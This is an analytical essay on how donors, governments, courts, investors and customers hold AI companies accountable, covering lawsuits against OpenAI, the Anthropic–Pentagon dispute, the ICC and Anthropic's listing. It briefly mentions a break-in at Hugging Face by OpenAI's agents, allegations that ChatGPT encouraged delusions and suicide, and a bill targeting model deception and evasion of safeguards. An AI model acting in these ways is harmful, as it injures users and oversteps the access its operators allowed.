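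A donor is closer to the kind of funder Grant and Keohane describe. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board, where he could ask questions. By the time Karnofsky left the board in 2021, OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a much richer backer in Microsoft.

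Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued to enforce the purpose of his gift. He argued that he had paid for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public, and that its leaders had turned it into a business for private gain. In May 2026 a jury rejected his suit, in which he sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

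Musk had a plausible standard in OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, but his right to enforce it was much more doubtful. The state attorney general usually enforces a nonprofit's mission, and a donor generally can do so only if the gift came with clear conditions. As a competitor, Musk also had commercial reasons to want OpenAI's restructuring undone.

Musk had lost the power to sanction OpenAI by withholding money years before he sued. By OpenAI's account, he held back funding in 2017 while negotiating for control of the company, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries in the meantime. This was a bargaining tactic, and it failed because OpenAI could find the money elsewhere. By 2024, when he first sued, OpenAI did not need his money. One jury's verdict doesn't settle what other donors can do, and a grant agreement with explicit conditions and a right to recover the money would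 be much stronger. But few people who want such conditions could now offer a leading AI company enough money to make it accept them.

Governments can hold AI suppliers fiscally accountable through contracts. A public contract resembles a grant more than an ordinary purchase, because officials spend money that a legislature provided, write the standard into the contract and can inspect the supplier's work. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those terms, the supplier must pay for its model's removal.

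A government could use the same clauses for safety. A bill in the U.S. Congress on AI used by the Defence Department covers "materially concerning model behavior", including deception, evasion of safeguards and the automation of AI research. But officials choose the conditions and may want fewer safeguards. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Defence Department pressed the company to drop limits on military use of its models.

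The sums are also small. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is less than a two-thousandth of the estimate for Anthropic's computing agreements. Losing a contract may cost a company more than the contract's value, because other customers may follow the government's lead. Even so, fiscal accountability mainly covers the work AI companies do for public money and has little effect on the models they build for everyone else.

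Even the partial hold that governments have as paying customers may weaken. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate companies that they also depend on for their own operations. An agency that uses one company's model for its daily work can't easily cancel the contract, even if the company behaves badly.

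## Legal accountability to courts

In Grant and Keohane's account, a court judges only whether the powerful obeyed the law, whereas a funder may cut a budget because it thinks a policy is foolish. If the court finds a violation, it can strike down an order, restrict what an official or agency may do, award damages or, in a criminal case, send someone to prison.

Where the law lets citizens sue, people can help hold the powerful accountable even if they never delegated any power to them. An injured outsider cannot dismiss a chief executive, order a regulator to investigate or cut a budget, but she can file a claim that the defendant has to answer. Her chances depend heavily on which country's courts will hear her because, as Grant and Keohane point out, there is no working global system of tort law, the branch of law under which people sue for injuries.

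### Suits against AI companies

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

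The central accusation is that OpenAI misled the public. State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general sue over a misleading claim without proving that it injured a particular customer, so these suits can succeed where a private one would fail. New Mexico has already won a comparable case against Meta. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an opinion piece by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, mentions a judgment that Meta violated the state's Unfair Practices Act because its safety practices for children were insufficient.

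OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. These plaintiffs have to prove that the company's product or carelessness caused a particular injury. In one of the first, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 blame ChatGPT for encouraging him. OpenAI replied in court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides can cite the same record of conversations, and a jury may have to decide how much a chatbot contributed to a death that had other possible causes.

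In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that copyright law allowed Anthropic to train its models on books but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

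The settlement was so large because American copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully copied without permission, even if the author cannot prove a loss. With hundreds of thousands of books at stake, Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid a trial. No American law sets comparable damages for a reckless training run. The settlement also covers very little of what the company does. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, and the courts have not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work. A second California judge, who also ruled for an AI company that June, said copying for training would often be illegal.

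All these standards apply only after something has gone wrong. Copyright law protects authors, consumer law protects people a company has misled, and tort law compensates the injured. None of them covers a company that took an enormous risk, admitted it, and happened to hurt nobody. Hugging Face might sue OpenAI over the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but nobody could have sued beforehand over the tests that led to it.

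Courts can do little about a safety promise that a company withdraws. Just Security reports that on 25 February 2026 Anthropic largely removed from its safety policy a commitment not to train or release models until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Customers who had relied on the old promise might have a claim, but the rest of the public would not.

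Lawsuits are least effective against the largest dangers. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent one. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk, so the company would pay before the disaster happened. This would be an improvement, but judges would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, and American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

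A company can ignore a court, especially a foreign one. Just Security notes that there is no settled way to punish a company, or often its chief executive, for defying legal orders. Some countries impose fines, and others have explored criminal liability. Blocking the service hurts its users, but it can make a company comply. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's social network X in August 2024, and within six weeks X had paid its fines and complied. X had millions of users in Brazil, though, and an AI company with few customers in a country would have less reason to comply.

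Courts can hold AI companies accountable for harm that victims can prove and for breaches of specific statutes. They can only partly do so for dangers that have not yet caused harm, because they have the authority and the sanctions but usually no standard to apply.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Governments can be defendants too, and the most important case so far arose from a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose.

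On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might spy on the government or sabotage its systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company. No other American company had received the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (the administration's new name for the Defense Department).

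The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. She ruled against the government on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute.

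The government's own records damaged its case. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After it became clear that Anthropic had no such access, the government argued instead that a future update might be "poisoned". The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Judge Lin wrote that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

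The judge voided the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and barred the agencies from carrying out the president's order. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no legal authority to give the order.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other statute, was much more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block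 US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises their reasons. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because Anthropic wanted more regulation of AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not give the department power to blacklist a supplier for openly enforcing limits on its product (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

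The two courts disagreed about the product as well as the law. When Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Judge Lin found, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and she saw no sign that it was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the problem. She wrote that in its work for the Pentagon, Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy, which was purely a contractual limit. If she is right, the label punished Anthropic for its bargaining position and opinions, but if the majority is right, the Pentagon was a cautious buyer rejecting an unreliable supplier.

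Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, sides with the government. He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, which her order allows, but a poor reason to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

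On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March injunction was also still open in October. For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the wider boycott has no legal force.

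The government was legally accountable in both courts, including the one where it won. It had to give reasons under rules it accepted and produce a record, and by August it had obeyed the California injunction for more than five months. But the courts were judging its treatment of a supplier. Neither had to decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the people those uses might harm were not parties. Outsiders could only file briefs, as the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians did in support of Anthropic in Washington.

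### Secret and military AI

Anthropic knew whom to sue, and for what, because the president had announced its punishment on social media, but people whom a classified AI system monitors or targets usually know much less.

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs **standing**, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They thought the government was probably listening to their calls with clients and sources abroad, and some had started travelling overseas to avoid talking by phone. The government kept its targets secret, so the plaintiffs could not show that interception was "certainly impending", and the Supreme Court therefore ruled five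 to four that they lacked standing.

The government had assured the Court that criminal defendants would learn of such surveillance and could challenge it, but later that year it emerged that prosecutors had not been telling them. A person who suspects that an AI system has flagged her as a security threat would face the same difficulty, and would have even less evidence if the system gave its operators no reasons.

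Even a plaintiff who was clearly injured may be unable to get the evidence, because the government can claim the **state secrets** privilege. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without showing it even to the trial judge. The widows settled for less than that judge had awarded them. When the report became public decades later, it described a badly maintained aircraft and contained no details of the secret equipment. The government would likely claim the same privilege for the logs of an AI targeting system. Some of those logs would help an enemy and others would only embarrass the government, and a judge can tell which are which only by reading them.

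Governments also enjoy **immunity**, so people can sue them only where they have consented. The United States has consented to many negligence claims, but not to those arising from combat in wartime. In July 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court rejected both claims. It held that the combat exception covers careless decisions, protects the weapon's makers, and applies even when Congress has not declared war.

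The same rule would probably defeat negligence claims over a wartime strike today, including the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and would probably protect companies whose software the military had used. The *Vincennes* families did eventually receive money, through a 1996 settlement between Iran and the United States, which Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families but did not admit legal liability, and no court ever ruled on what the crew had done.

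Congress can also bar court review by statute. Under one of the laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic, if the government limits disclosure of its determination, no federal court may review what it did under that authority. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the wording may protect only the decision to keep the reasons secret, and Anthropic had several other ways around it. Judge Lin did review the designation, but the same provision might give more protection to a government that acted quietly.

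In an autocracy the courts cannot safely rule against the leadership. Citizens in China can sue officials under the administrative litigation law, and sometimes win, but the law excludes acts of state in fields such as defence and foreign affairs. The Communist Party also leads the courts.

Courts can therefore hold democratic governments accountable when those governments openly injure someone who has the money and legal right to sue. Courts can only partly hold them accountable for secret and military uses of AI, where the law sets standards but plaintiffs often lack the evidence or the right to a hearing. An autocracy's own courts do not hold its leaders accountable.

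### The International Criminal Court

Grant and Keohane's example of legal accountability is the International Criminal Court (ICC). It tries individuals, not governments or companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and only if national courts are unwilling or unable. Victims cannot bring a case themselves, but they may present their views during a trial and receive reparations after a conviction, so Grant and Keohane's description of the court as having no participatory element is slightly too strong.

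About 120 states are members of the International Criminal Court, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States, China or Russia. The court can try a member state's nationals for crimes committed anywhere, and anyone for most crimes committed on a member's territory. A state that has not joined can also accept its jurisdiction, as Ukraine did before the court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023. An American or Chinese official who used AI to plan a massacre in Kenya, a member, could in principle stand trial. The court could not try the same official for a massacre in Iran unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States and China can each veto a referral.

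The ICC's standards suit deliberate atrocities better than malfunctions. War crimes normally require intent and knowledge, so a commander who trusts a faulty targeting system in good faith has probably committed none. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their forces that they should have known about, but if an AI system selects a wrong target that nobody intended, there may be no underlying crime to prevent.

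The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on states to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, hosted Putin in 2024 and did not arrest him, despite the court's warrant. The Philippines handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025, but by then he had left office and fallen out with his successor. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's officials, partly over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and his administration later imposed them on several judges. Grant and Keohane observed twenty years earlier that powerful states often resist international legal accountability.

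The ICC therefore reaches officials whose own governments will surrender them. It only partly reaches the leaders of the United States and China, whose governments reject its authority and can keep them out of its custody. It cannot try companies, so it could reach an AI developer only by prosecuting executives who knowingly helped with a crime.

### Suing an international body

International organisations have immunity because one with a hundred member states could hardly function if any judge in any of them could freeze its accounts. Grant and Keohane thought that courts in democracies could nevertheless demand that the World Bank and the IMF follow due process. Two American cases suggest that outsiders should not expect much from this.

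In 2008 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The loan agreement required the plant's owner to protect the surrounding area. Local fishermen and farmers said the plant had damaged their air, land and water, and the corporation's internal watchdog criticised its supervision of the project. Budha Ismail Jam and others sued the corporation in Washington, where it has its headquarters.

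The lower courts dismissed the suit because they thought international organisations had almost complete immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. It held that a 1945 law gives these organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities connected to the United States. The plaintiffs still lost, because the lower courts decided that the case was really about how a power plant in India had been run. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal.

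An American customer might therefore be able to sue an international AI laboratory that sold access to its models from a US headquarters, while a person harmed by those models in India would face the same obstacle as the fishermen. The member states could block both suits by giving the laboratory wider immunity in its founding treaty than the 1945 law provides.

The United Nations has this wider immunity. In October 2010 sewage from a camp of UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and nearly 10,000 people died. A treaty obliges the UN to provide some way of settling private claims against it, but in 2013 it refused to consider the victims' claims, saying they would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not keep its immunity if it broke its side of the treaty. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016) a federal appeals court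 held that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it met that obligation.

That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to the Haitian people. The UN announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected, but member states contributed only a small part of the money. The victims had strong evidence and a treaty that promised them some kind of hearing, but no court or tribunal would judge their claims.

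States can give an international body its own court. The European Union has its own judges, and a company that the European Commission fines under the AI Act can ask them to cancel or reduce the fine. The founders of an AI laboratory could do something similar, waive its immunity for certain injuries, or set up in advance the kind of claims commission that the UN never created for Haiti. Under the usual rules, customers and others with commercial claims could hold the laboratory legally accountable, but people it harmed abroad could not.

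## Market accountability to investors and customers

In Grant and Keohane's market accountability, investors withhold money or charge more for it, and customers stop buying. This is accountability only if they are punishing a breach of a standard the company has accepted. They can act on a suspicion, without the evidence a plaintiff needs in court, but they can't demand documents as a regulator can, so Grant and Keohane think the mechanism depends on information being widely available.

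### Selling a share or voting it

Shareholders can hold a company accountable by voting or by selling their shares. Voting is a form of delegated power, because owners entrust the company to directors and can replace them. It therefore belongs in the same category as oversight by the boards and trusts that hire and fire chief executives. Selling is market accountability, and it needs nobody's agreement. For Anthropic's public investors, selling is almost the only option, since the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the general vote.

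Investors who sell their shares take no money out of the company, but if many want to sell, the price falls, and the company gets less for each share it next issues. To raise $10 billion at $83 a share, a company must issue about 120 million shares. At $75.61 it must issue about 132 million, so its existing owners, including the founders, give up a stake about 10% larger for the same money. Staff who receive shares as pay also lose money when the price falls.

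Investors have the most power over a company just before they give it money. After that, they can only trade their stakes with one another until the company needs more money.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. That was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors bought shares in the largest offering ever, despite knowing from the filing that they would have little say and despite its warning, noted by Lichtenberg, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

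*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) put the first day's close at just over $97. Five days later the shares fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). Nobody could say for certain why, though *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes one analyst who thought investors were moving into other companies. Sellers don't have to give reasons, so even a chief executive who wanted to respond to them would not have known what to fix.

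Anthropic's spending commitments are too large for it to ignore investors indefinitely. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the prospectus, puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The listing and a private sale of shares to business partners raised about $117 billion after fees, or 13% of that total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more shareholders, and any of them could refuse.

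Only $70.7 billion of the commitments fell due in the year after September 2026, so the new money more than covers that amount. By selling about 6% of its shares to the public, Anthropic got well over a year in which it hardly needs investors.

The private buyers have more leverage than the public, though they may not use it to demand caution. Anthropic (2026) named them when it announced the closing of the sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Together they paid $26 billion for nonvoting shares. Most of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Zinner notes that their contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, although he found no sign that a supplier had used these rights to pressure the company. Suppliers earn more when Anthropic buys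 more computing power, so they have little reason to want it to slow down.

The listing did help outsiders in one respect. A listed company must publish its accounts every quarter and disclose its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Regulators, journalists and customers can read the same documents.

### Borrowing for data centres

Hyperscalers, the large technology companies that own the biggest data centres, are borrowing heavily to build more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of the bonds that financially sound companies will issue. The Bank also put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment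 as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's private sale is circular because a chip company invests in Anthropic and gets some of the money back as payment for chips. The opacity matters more for accountability, because lenders who can't work out who owes what to whom can't judge a company's finances very well, let alone its safety.

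The Bank reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. It also warns that recent incidents have exposed how hard AI agents are to control, but it treats this as a risk to the financial system and gives no sign that lenders charge careless developers more. It would be surprising if they did. A lender to Google's parent, Alphabet, for example, expects to be repaid largely from advertising revenue, and would worry about a badly tested AI model only if it severely damaged that revenue.

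If confidence in AI collapsed, borrowing costs would rise across the industry and AI development would slow, possibly by a lot. This would be a constraint rather than accountability, because it would hurt careful developers along with reckless ones.

### What shareholders object to

A listed company meets all four conditions for accountability to its investors. It recognises their claims, has to give them information and suffers when they sell. The standard they hold it to is financial, because shareholders' common interest is profit. Grant and Keohane's doubt that shareholders will object to gains made at outsiders' expense concerns this standard.

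Investors care about harm to outsiders when the company has to pay for it. Fines, lawsuits and boycotts reduce profits, so shareholders may want the company to avoid them. Market accountability to investors therefore protects the public mostly when regulators, courts or customers are strong enough to penalize the company.

Market accountability is weakest for catastrophes, because shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, however much damage the company does. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a risk that could cause $15 trillion of harm. Its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss, and would keep all the profit if nothing went wrong.

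An index fund has a reason to think differently from other shareholders, because it owns a slice of nearly every large company and a disaster caused by one of them would hurt the rest of its portfolio. But it can't sell a company's shares in protest while the company remains in the index. It can only vote, and founders who control a company can outvote it.

### Do investors charge for founder control?

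If investors disliked having no say, they might pay less for shares in companies whose founders keep the votes. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, calculated the returns from buying shares in 9,253 American listings from 1980 to 2024 at the end of their first day and holding them for three years. He compared these returns with those of the stock market as a whole and of older listed companies of similar size and valuation.

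| Listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Against the market (points) | Against similar companies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than one share class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 | +18.6 |
| Technology, one share class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 | −2.4 |
| Other, more than one share class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 | −12.1 |
| Other, one share class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 | −13.8 |

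People who bought shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights did well, possibly because they demanded a lower price in return for accepting founder control. Suppose a share will be worth $100 in three years. Wary investors who pay only $70 for it earn 43% over that period, while relaxed investors who pay $84 earn 19%. Ritter's averages are consistent with such a discount, but also with a few companies, such as Google and Facebook, doing far better than anybody expected. High returns therefore don't show whether investors punish founders for insulating themselves.

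More recent figures are much worse. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) covers American companies that raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. The typical company where some owners had a larger share of the votes than of the equity trailed the market by 22.4 percentage points a year, compared with 16 for companies with one share class. Of the companies with disproportionate votes that had full price records, 79% lost more than 70% of their value at some point, compared with 50% of the single-class companies. Companies that sold the smallest fraction of their shares, as Anthropic did, tended to fall furthest.

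The two studies' results differ partly because a few huge successes can raise Ritter's averages but not MSCI's medians. MSCI's sample is also small, with 30 companies in each group, many of which listed at the peak of the boom in 2020 and 2021. MSCI does not claim to have proved that unequal votes caused the losses. Its study looks more like Anthropic's case because it covers only large listings, but I would not rely much on either study as a forecast.

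Neither study contains evidence that investors made founders pay heavily for control at the time of listing. In MSCI's study, buyers seem to have paid too much, which would benefit founders rather than penalize them. By Ritter's count, 5.7% of technology companies that listed in 2014 had more than one class of share, against nearly half in 2025. That increase is hard to explain if the cost to founders was steep.

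It isn't clear that the public should want investors to put a lower value on Anthropic because its trust can overrule them, since that arrangement is supposed to let the company put safety above profit.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers had a clearer complaint in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the reaction as measured by the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. New downloads fell 13%, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US app store, from 124th a month earlier.

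Most ChatGPT users stayed. Its daily users in the United States were only 2% below the previous week's, and its mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. Percentages like 295% look dramatic because few people delete an app on an ordinary day.

The protest still got a response from Sam Altman, who wrote "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He was probably not answering customers alone, but he accepted their complaint in public, which gave them a standard to hold him to. In 2008, Keohane had advised companies to maintain links with campaigning groups so that they would hear such demands in time, and OpenAI plainly had not heard this one in time.

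The promise protected only Americans, though people in other countries had at least as much reason to worry about American military surveillance. Customers also can't see how the Pentagon uses the models, so they can't check whether it keeps to the new terms.

The campaign, called QuitGPT, carried on. By June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a youth-led movement with a broader objection to OpenAI's power and ambitions. Its organisers counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), which also lists $25 million that OpenAI's president gave to a political group supporting Trump. The figure counts pledges rather than cancellations, and nobody outside the campaign has checked it. Even if every pledge were genuine, they would amount to less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's monthly users, who passed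 a billion that month according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

Pearl (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* that ChatGPT's share fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, found that many people were choosing Google's Gemini. Google also has a Pentagon contract, so leaving OpenAI for Google over military work would be inconsistent, and most people who switched to Gemini probably just preferred it.

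Users can easily switch between AI assistants, which makes a boycott easier to start but limits the damage to the company. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, found that two-thirds had used ChatGPT in the past six months, nearly half had used Gemini, and people routinely kept two or three assistants at once. Someone who already has both apps can stop using one for a week and then return to it.

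Customers have had more success when they wanted something for themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored the older model after users, many of them attached to it, objected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI retired GPT-4o permanently the next February, with about two weeks' notice. But the parents suing OpenAI over their 16-year-old son's death blame GPT-4o. If they are right, customers used their influence to keep a dangerous product on sale.

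### Business customers and free models

Grant and Keohane expect consumer pressure to work better on firms with well-known brands than on anonymous ones. They also consider media companies vulnerable, and quote a remark that a media company has nothing to sell except its credibility. AI assistants depend on credibility in a similar way, since users can't check most of the answers they get. OpenAI and Anthropic both fit the description. The events of February support the prediction about which firms customers will target, but give less support on how much damage customers can do.

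Many people use AI without knowing which company made it. A bank's customer service line may run on a model from a company the caller has never heard of, and the caller can only complain to the bank. The bank has much more power over the developer. It can write conditions into the contract, ask for test results and take a large payment elsewhere. But it will mostly care about price, reliability, confidential data and its own legal risk. Those concerns overlap with the public's when a model leaks data, but hardly at all when a developer trains a dangerous model in its own laboratory.

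Business customers can also punish restraint. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the rush to Claude as evidence that Anthropic's safety mission and commercial interests may fit together better than critics assumed. That may be true of consumers, but in the same week Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it wouldn't remove its safeguards.

Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, are even harder to boycott. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, often for free, so there is no subscription to cancel, and downloaded copies keep working whatever the developer does next. Angry customers could still boycott Alibaba's cloud computing and online shops, but they have little to boycott at a laboratory that only gives models away.

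Market accountability therefore applies only partly to AI companies. Investors judge them by financial results, which reflect harm to outsiders only when that harm costs the company money. Consumers can hold a well-known company to its promises about conduct they can see, although the penalty has been small so far. Market accountability barely applies to open-weight developers that have nothing else to sell, or to any company's unreleased models.

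### Governments and their bondholders

Governments have no shareholders, but most of them borrow, and lenders can charge them more. This pressure can change a policy faster than voters or members of parliament usually do. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold its bonds, and its borrowing costs jumped. Within a month the government had reversed most of the cuts and the prime minister, Liz Truss, had announced her resignation.

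Even large, powerful states now seem to depend on markets to some extent, though Grant and Keohane thought they did not. In April 2025 President Trump suspended most of his new tariffs for 90 days after investors sold US government bonds, and said he had been watching the bond market.

Bondholders want to know whether they will get their money back, and what it will be worth. If a government used AI to spy on its critics, bondholders would have no reason to sell unless they expected the spying to cost it money. If AI made the economy grow faster, they would probably accept lower interest rates. When a government's borrowing costs rise, bondholders may not be judging the government at all. The Bank of England attributes part of the recent rise in France's borrowing costs to fiscal and political uncertainty, and part to hedge funds that were selling to reduce their own debts. It also suspects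 that investment in AI is pushing up interest rates worldwide, in which case governments are paying more partly because companies are building data centres.

Lenders could adopt a safety standard if borrowers wrote one into the terms of their debt. In 2022 Chile sold a bond whose interest rate rises if the country misses its climate targets. A government or an AI company could similarly agree to pay a higher rate if an independent inspector found that it had broken a safety commitment. This arrangement would meet all four conditions. But the penalty would have to be much larger than usual for such bonds, because an extra quarter of a percentage point on $10 billion of debt costs only $25 million a year.

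China's government has even less to fear from investors, because it borrows mainly at home, much of it from state-controlled banks. Market accountability therefore applies to many governments as borrowers, but not as holders of advanced AI.

### International bodies

Grant and Keohane list no market mechanism among those that constrain multilateral organisations. The United Nations has no shareholders and few paying customers. The World Bank sells bonds, and in 2000 campaigners called for a boycott of them to protest against its lending policies. San Francisco and several other American cities promised not to buy any. The Bank kept its top credit rating because its member states have promised to provide more money if it can't repay its debts. Buyers of its bonds are in effect trusting those governments, and hardly need to consider how the Bank lends.

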